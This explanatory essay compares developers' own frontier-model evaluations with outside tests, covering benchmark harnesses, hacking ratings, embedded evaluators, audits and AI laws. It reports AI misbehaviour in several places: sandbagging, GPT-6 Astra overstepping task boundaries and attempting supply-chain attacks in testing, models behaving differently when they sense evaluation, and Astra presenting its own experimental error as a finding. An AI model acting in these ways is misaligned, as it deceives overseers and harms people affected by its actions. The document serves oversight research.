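Safeguard tests check whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop the model from giving harmful help. Behavioural tests look for problems that can arise even when nobody asks for anything harmful, such as the model deceiving its user, going beyond its task or deliberately doing badly in a test to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Some testers read the model's written reasoning for signs of these problems.

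The developer publishes a system card when it releases the model. The card reports the developer's own tests and may also summarise outside work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work, but only one regularly produces a second measurement.

In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, they tested areas such as hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, and the teams testing hacking and biology had versions with and without safeguards. The teams may publish their own reports, subject to OpenAI's review and approval.

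In a methodology review, outsiders examine a company's test without repeating it. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company had trained copies of the model to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with it, an experiment that few organisations outside the major laboratories could run. OpenAI changed the test in response to the reviewers' comments, and recorded which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected others.

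OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on realistic tasks and score its usefulness. Biologists did this with a helpful-only model for GPT-5 and judged how much it would help a novice. Their answers add expert judgement but cannot confirm or contradict a particular score in the system card.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goals by playing, and its score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published that figure together with a score of 62.7% for the same model.

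The difference comes from the harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

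| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI quoted the best of 12 results, but it did not inflate a result of its own, because an outside body measured both figures. The usual comparison of 99.9% with 62.7% gives a gap of 37 points but mixes two levels of effort. With both harnesses at the same level, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

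The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the harness made a large difference, but it overstates the contrast, since a harness can't play the games without a capable model. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported that the older Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness and 30.16% without it. Strands ran this test itself, and if it used the public games, its developers could have adjusted the harness to suit them. If the result holds up, a near-perfect score with a specially adapted harness no longer distinguishes a newer model from an older one.

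A customer choosing between companies' models needs them tested under the same conditions, as in the standard harness. An assessor trying to find out what skilled users could do with a model should use the higher score, because users can build or buy a better harness. If the test had concerned a dangerous skill, an assessor using only the standard harness would have seriously underestimated what GPT-6 Astra could do.

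The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a smaller gap. In November 2026 it scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's comparison with people also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when it ran with the harness adapted for OpenAI. The median includes only players who completed the level.

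### Two gaps from 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark created by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%.

OpenAI tested an earlier version of o3 than Epoch did, and probably used much more computing power. ARC Prize, which had also tested the earlier version, said that the released model was different and that all its compute settings were smaller. Epoch used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI's result may have come from an older set of 180. OpenAI's claim could have been true of the model it tested, but customers never received that model with those settings.

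The same month, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, putting it in second place. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked about 32nd. The test was the same for both versions, so the cause of the gap is much clearer than for o3. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised. Chance may also have raised the entry's score, because Meta had privately tested many variants.

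Both cases resemble face recognition companies sending NIST prototypes that customers cannot necessarily buy. A developer and an outsider may test different models under the same name. Others could download the released Llama model, test it and discover the difference, but they could not have checked a safety test of an unreleased checkpoint this way.

### Benchmark scores and professional work

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra handled "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". In a related test, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded their work by the standards it applies to its employees.

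*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's accuracy and judgement were therefore not unmatched on these tasks. However, eleven tasks at one research group cannot disprove a claim about professional work in general, and OpenAI may have had different occupations in mind.

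A score of 65% does not mean that a model could do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues said that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. However, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably. If it had stayed in with a perfect score, and all tasks counted equally, the average would have been about 68%.

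When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This mistake is a common risk in AI testing, and an evaluator who made it in a test of dangerous skills would report that a model was safer than it is.

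Epoch also combines many benchmark scores into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Although GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, Fable 5.1 led it by three points in software engineering.

In November the index was an even poorer guide to the results on Epoch's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had roughly equal index scores, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, and that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Epoch produced both the index and the grading, so a developer's exaggeration cannot explain the difference. The index and the tasks measure different things, much as a face recognition algorithm's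 result on good photographs differs from its performance on a street.

The benchmarks may also have faults. Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had recently looked at eight of them. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### The "Critical" rating for hacking

OpenAI's rating of its own models is the clearest case of agreement on a safety finding. When OpenAI first discussed GPT-6 Astra, it said its preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level for hacking. It later released the model with a Critical rating. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in the system card it published on 17 November 2026.

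The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested both models on a simulated company network named Zero Energy. Unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no weakness planted for models to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

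GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The AI Security Institute stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what members of the public could do with them.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which puts its true success rate there at 78% or higher with 95% confidence. Headlines gave the time of its fastest run, about five hours. The median was 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

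AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. It had direct evidence for the attack criterion, because the models received only a general goal and had to find their own way in. AISI ran its own test on its own network rather than repeating OpenAI's. From 10 to 13 November, it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have differed slightly from the released version.

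In some ways, the network was also easier to attack than a well-defended company's. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no staff to notice and respond to an intruder. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, although the models still had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but was also simpler to search.

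For these reasons, the result does not show how often the models would succeed against a real company. AISI nevertheless called it "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or more time might bring out further abilities. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure does not prove that it can't do the task, since it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

Sceptics mainly worry that a developer will miss or play down a danger. Agreement on a high rating is less informative about that worry, because OpenAI had already assigned its highest rating and AISI could not have found that it was too low. AISI could have disagreed only by failing to find support for the rating. An outside test of a model that its developer had rated as safe would be a stricter check.

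### What Irregular found

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the share of challenges that each model solved:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
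| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

GPT-6 Astra was clearly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels are only rough.

Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition of Critical has an exploit criterion and an attack criterion, and a model needs to meet only one. Both require success against hardened systems or targets. Irregular's results do not support the rating under the exploit criterion, but AISI's support it under the attack criterion, so the rating can still be right.

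The apparent disagreement depends partly on the meaning of "hardened". Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices and passed an expert review of its design, so AISI could reasonably call it hardened. It may still have been easier to break into than the products in Irregular's Elite group, which their makers may have spent years protecting. Without a shared scale of difficulty, two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model is Critical.

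OpenAI also advertised a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on another hacking test, ExploitBench. The model still failed most of Irregular's challenges, so ExploitBench had become too easy to show the limits of the model's ability.

Irregular's work also bears on a question AISI left open. In a separate set of short tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at evasion 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the newer model was much better at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection. Zero Energy had no security staff, so GPT-6 Astra may have done better there than it would against a company watching for intruders.

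Neither outside test matched OpenAI's own conditions closely enough to check any particular number in the system card. Irregular and OpenAI also worked together. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

### Differences between versions of one model

Two results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much the exact version can matter. In April 2026 the model became the first to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and weaker simulated network with a planted route. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

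AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. If Anthropic had reported the newer result and AISI only the older one, readers might have thought the company had exaggerated, even though both tests used the same network and a model with the same name.

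The improvement could also be partly luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, ten attempts each would still produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, was therefore fair for the first Mythos checkpoint, but GPT-5.5 had half as many successes as the newer one. With so few attempts, the number of finished attacks cannot reliably rank similar models. The average number of steps uses more of the information from each attempt.

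Scores also depend on how many tokens a model uses. AISI plotted the steps that models completed against the tokens they used, up to 100 million per attempt. A developer that stopped its own test after far fewer tokens could get a lower score from the same version of the model.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

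Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some factual accuracy tests. Its own o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more errors.

Each company reported some results that favoured its competitor, which makes it less likely that either designed its tests to favour its own models. The comparison was still uneven. A developer knows its own models best and has often built its tests around their weaknesses, so equal effort on both companies' models would have been difficult. OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact comparison.

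The exercise also provided few matched pairs, because neither company repeated the tests behind the other's system cards. Anthropic could not have done so for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without a system card. Anthropic's findings about that model were still useful because they filled a gap in what OpenAI had published.

### Claims about a model's behaviour

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model behaves as its developers and users intend. The company also said that the model excelled at staying within the boundaries of its tasks. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests had found violations of those boundaries and gaps in monitoring. Open source maintainers are the people who maintain freely available software.

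In this case, outside evaluators found more trouble than a customer would expect from OpenAI's public description. The findings do not prove that the description was false, because a model could be better aligned than every competitor and still sometimes overstep, particularly in tests designed to provoke it. To settle the question, someone would have to run several companies' models through the same tasks and publish how often each one overstepped. Gooding wrote for Socket, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against software supply chain attacks.

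For a user, the absolute rate may matter more than the ranking. If a model oversteps in one task out of 1,000, a company that runs 100,000 tasks a week will have about 100 incidents a week, even if every other model oversteps more often.

### How few safety results match

The table shows how closely the developers' results and the outside results matched. "Unclear" means that the published information does not settle the question.

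| Developer's result | Outside result | Same version? | Same test and setup? | Same effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% with the standard harness | Yes | Same games, different harness | No |
| o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | About 10% | No | No | Probably not |
| Llama 4 Maverick ranks second | Released version ranks about 32nd | No | Yes | Unclear |
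| GPT-6 Astra is "unmatched" at professional work | Level with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's tasks | Probably | No | Unclear |
| **Safety** | | | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical for hacking | AISI's network broken into in 12 of 12 runs | Nearly | No | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra is Critical for hacking | No success against Irregular's hardest targets | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety findings, 2025 | Each company's tests of the other's models | Mostly | No | Probably not |
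| GPT-6 Astra respects the limits of its tasks | Violations in independent tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the four safety comparisons is known to match on version, setup and effort. Three of them concern OpenAI's Astra models, so they reveal little about other developers. The results are also mixed. AISI supported OpenAI's rating, Irregular found less ability against hardened targets than the rating might suggest, and the tests Gooding described found worse behaviour than OpenAI had advertised. Reviewers have calculated an average gap for medical imaging, but there are too few cases to do so here.

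Comparisons of safeguards are even scarcer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's work on GPT-5.5 included an assessment of its safeguards. But a developer can change its filters after release, so two tests run a month apart may cover different protections.

Most outside assessors also lack the access needed to repeat a developer's safety tests. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Some closer comparisons may have been made privately. The AI Security Institute said it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, but outsiders can compare its results with the developer's for only a handful of them.

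## What the gaps imply for trusting frontier safety evaluations

Brundage and colleagues distrust safety claims that companies check for themselves, partly because of the record of self-checking in other industries. Vision systems are part of that record. An argument from them to frontier models has four steps:

1. Outside tests of vision products often give worse results than the vendors published.
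2. The gaps arise because vendors profit from good results, choose their own tests and sell to customers who use the products under different conditions.
3. Frontier developers also profit from good results, choose their own safety tests and release models that people use in ways the tests did not cover.
4. Outsiders should therefore expect some frontier safety results to look worse when someone else checks them, and should rely on them less until then.

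### How well the argument holds

The evidence that products do worse in outside tests is strongest in medical imaging, where 70 of 86 algorithms lost accuracy on external data. The typical loss was modest, and drops of 20 points or more were uncommon. If frontier models follow the same pattern, many safety results will be roughly right and a few will be badly wrong. A doctor can catch some of an X-ray product's mistakes, but a single bad error in a safety test could lead a company to release a model that helps someone carry out a serious attack.

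The evidence that incentives explain the gaps is weaker. Studies with vendor involvement did not report significantly higher accuracy than other studies, and the largest measured gaps came from harder cases, different scanners and stricter reference standards. These factors can mislead even an honest company, so a reader who fully trusts a developer still has reason to ask which version its staff tested, with what tools and for how long.

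Frontier developers are exposed to the same problem of changed conditions. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, criticises the usual practice of giving outsiders only the final version of a model shortly before release. A company may use a model internally long before the public sees it, and some of the most severe risks could arise then. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. NIST's face recognition tests have a similar limit, because they leave out the customer's camera. (Apollo Research now works as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if companies accept its argument.)

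Frontier models can also recognise when they are being tested. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, summarised in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. Face recognition software can't recognise a test and change its behaviour in response. The difference between laboratory and field results could therefore be larger for a frontier model's behaviour than for a camera system, though nobody has measured it well enough to say by how much.

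### Where the comparison breaks down

Once doctors confirm which patients had cancer, a hospital can count how many the software missed. Frontier safety tests have no settled equivalent. If a model rated safe never contributes to a biological attack, the rating may have been right, nobody may have tried, or other defences may have worked. Testers use stand-ins such as simulated computer networks, and experts disagree about how closely these resemble real targets.

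Even people who see the same evidence can be unsure what it means. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. It reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. An outside result that differs from a developer's is therefore not necessarily correct. This doesn't make the developer's result more reliable, since the developer has no better measure of harm.

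Frontier models also change within months, while a hospital may use one version of an X-ray product for years. A company's procedures usually last longer than its models, so readers may learn more from past audits about how the company tests than about its latest release. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

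Some frontier developers publish unflattering results. OpenAI gave two of its own models its highest danger rating for hacking. Anthropic, which argues in its risk reports that its models are safe enough to develop and use, has let METR publish criticism of those reports. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about the danger of a model automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

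The August report got a better review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In both cases the outside reviewer's assessment was less reassuring than the developer's, which is consistent with the argument from vision systems. But the disagreements were about reasoning and a warning threshold, and in August the two sides agreed on the overall risk. Two reviews of one company by one reviewer can't establish how large the gap typically is. They do show that an outside reviewer can get a company to revise a safety argument, whereas a similar influence on face recognition vendors is hard to demonstrate.

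### What a clean result is worth

Weak testing usually lowers a vision vendor's score, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, failing to elicit a model's full abilities makes it look safer than it is. This error biases the decision towards release, even when nobody intended it.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous capability. The test never raises a false alarm, but it catches only some of the models that have the capability. After a clean result, the remaining chance is:

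Remaining chance = [prior × (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior)]

The prior is the chance before testing, and the sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test catches. For 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, the results are:

| Dangerous models the test catches | Clean results | Dangerous models among the clean results | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
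| 90% | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 70% | 860 | 60 | 7.0% |
| 50% | 900 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 18.4% |

All four tests could produce the same headline, "no dangerous capability found". That result lowers the chance of danger to about an eighth of its starting value if it comes from the best test, but barely changes it if it comes from the worst. The worst test also produces this headline most often, in 98% of cases compared with 82% for the best.

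Assuming no false alarms makes little difference here. If the best test wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless models, the chance of danger after a clean result would rise only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The prior matters much more. If it were 50%, a clean result would leave a 9% chance of danger with the best test and 33% with a test that catches half of the dangerous models. The prior is likely to rise as models become more capable, so a clean result from an equally accurate test may be less reassuring now than it was last year.

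A test is more likely to detect a capability if the model gets more attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, as the first network attack results for Claude Mythos Preview suggested, a single attempt has a 70% chance of failing, but ten independent attempts have only about a 3% chance of all failing. Tools can matter just as much, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different harnesses showed.

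If two tests each catch half of the dangerous models, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch three quarters. A model that passes both would then have a 5.9% chance of being dangerous. But if both tests miss the same models, perhaps because both teams use the developer's tools, the second test adds nothing and the chance stays at 11%, the same as after one test. Evaluators need different methods to find abilities that the developer's test is too weak to reveal.

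**Unpublished warnings.** Suppose a company uses the best test but withholds half of its warnings and announces those models as clean. Of every 1,000 models, it would announce 910 as clean, and 110 of those (12%) would be dangerous. Its announcements would be slightly less reassuring than those of an honest company whose test catches only half of dangerous models. A better test would not solve this problem, but an outside assessor who can see the results and is free to publish them might.

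A system card that reports finding no dangerous ability is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know roughly how often the test would detect that ability in a model that had it. Developers seldom have a reliable figure for this. Frontier testers could copy NPL's use of known subjects by starting with a model that specialists have already shown, after a long effort, to have a dangerous ability. A second team that has not been told about this finding could then run the developer's usual test on the model to see whether it detects the ability.

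### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much the assessors accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which grade the audit rather than the model. A thorough audit could therefore have a high level even if its conclusion about the model was damning.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a near-term goal for the leading developers.

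AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Until then, an audit can make it less likely that the company has hidden warnings, but cannot rule it out.

Levels alone would not stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would standardise contract terms so that companies could not shop around for a favourable opinion. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, would be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

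### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

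Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove material in predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories.

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published three weeks later, shows how much evidence redaction can keep from readers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the predefined categories EconoTimes describes. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

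METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know for which conclusions they are relying on METR's judgement. Buyers of face recognition software get much more information from NIST, which publishes the actual error rates.

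When readers cannot see the evidence, the assessor's independence matters more. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

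In November, METR said that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold, which is some evidence of independent judgement but does not answer the objection about authority. Anthropic has compared METR's staff with resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

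### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme of embedded assessments on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The rules also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and waiting periods for assessors.

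Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of later models. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

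Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). Of the published plans, this comes closest to checking how much a developer's own tests miss.

None of this work could have informed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published the day after announcing the programme. Four months is also long compared with the interval between models, so Apollo Research's findings may be most useful if they concern OpenAI's methods rather than a single model.

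On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) reported that the company's pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, but considers the four assessors credible and their projects valuable, and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access later.

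### Why developers limit access

Like the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic cites both security and commercial secrecy as reasons for withholding information. In Anthropic's case, commercial secrecy covers details of computing power and training. The security concern is stronger than in face recognition, because a full account of how testers got a model to break into a network could serve as instructions, whereas a camera's published miss rate gives a criminal little practical help.

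Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding evidence from the public, but it has some merit. If a report explained exactly how a company had sped up its AI research, competitors could copy the method, and the whole field might move faster. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction prevents this or spares the company embarrassment.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. Auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. Regulators who have the full report could judge the redactions, though the public would have to trust them to do it.

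Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and who hold no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, said evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results difficult to compare. Solaiman also said that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

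### How the new checks compare with NIST

The table sets the other checks beside NIST's tests on three protections:

| Check | Test material hidden from the developer? | Same method for every company? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, by name |
| NPL tests for British police | Probably | Largely, for products of the same kind | Yes, by name |
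| External validation in hospitals | Usually | No, methods vary by study | Often, sometimes without product names |
| METR at Anthropic | No fixed test set | No | Yes, with redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Depends on the project | No, each has its own scope | Yes, with redactions and possible delays |
| Auditors due under the White House accord | Not specified in the published deadlines | Not specified | Not specified |

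NIST can hide its photographs because it runs the software itself. Most frontier models stay on the developer's computers, so an outsider's test questions pass through the company's systems. Outsiders would have to trust the company not to look at the questions or train on them. If one company had seen a secret test, comparing its score with its competitors' scores would no longer be fair.

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closer to NIST's method when it tests several companies' models on the same simulated network and publishes the results. For risks inside companies, the closest thing to a common method is an exercise that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies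 approved which confidential details METR could disclose. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where its report said otherwise.

Embedded assessors also see things that NIST does not. NIST never examines how a face recognition company chose its internal tests or whether customers use the software properly. An assessor working inside a frontier company may be able to find out whether its monitors cover all internal uses and how staff respond to a warning. This access is better suited to judging whether a company's safety argument is sound than to ranking companies. A regulator would need both an embedded assessor's findings and comparative tests like NIST's.

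### Auditors due by the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. In September, all six had signed the White House's AI accord, which set no dates for its commitments. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety".

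By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will introduce technical controls, including ones that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says its embedded programme fulfils the accord, so some companies may need to change little. The auditors will also start before the minimum standards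 are due, and companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor who checks a company only against its own rules may find that it followed them without learning whether they were adequate.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of these risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Unlike the FTC's order against IntelliVision, which was imposed on one company after the fact, the law covers every large frontier developer in advance.

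New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state requires developers to hire an outside auditor. A company in California could comply by disclosing that no outsider had taken part.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The European Commission can also require access to a model and evaluate it itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Neither METR nor NIST has this legal right to test without an invitation.

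Under a voluntary EU code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the act, signatories are also expected to bring in independent outside evaluators. Exceptions apply if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Few organisations can do this work, so companies could use the second exception often.
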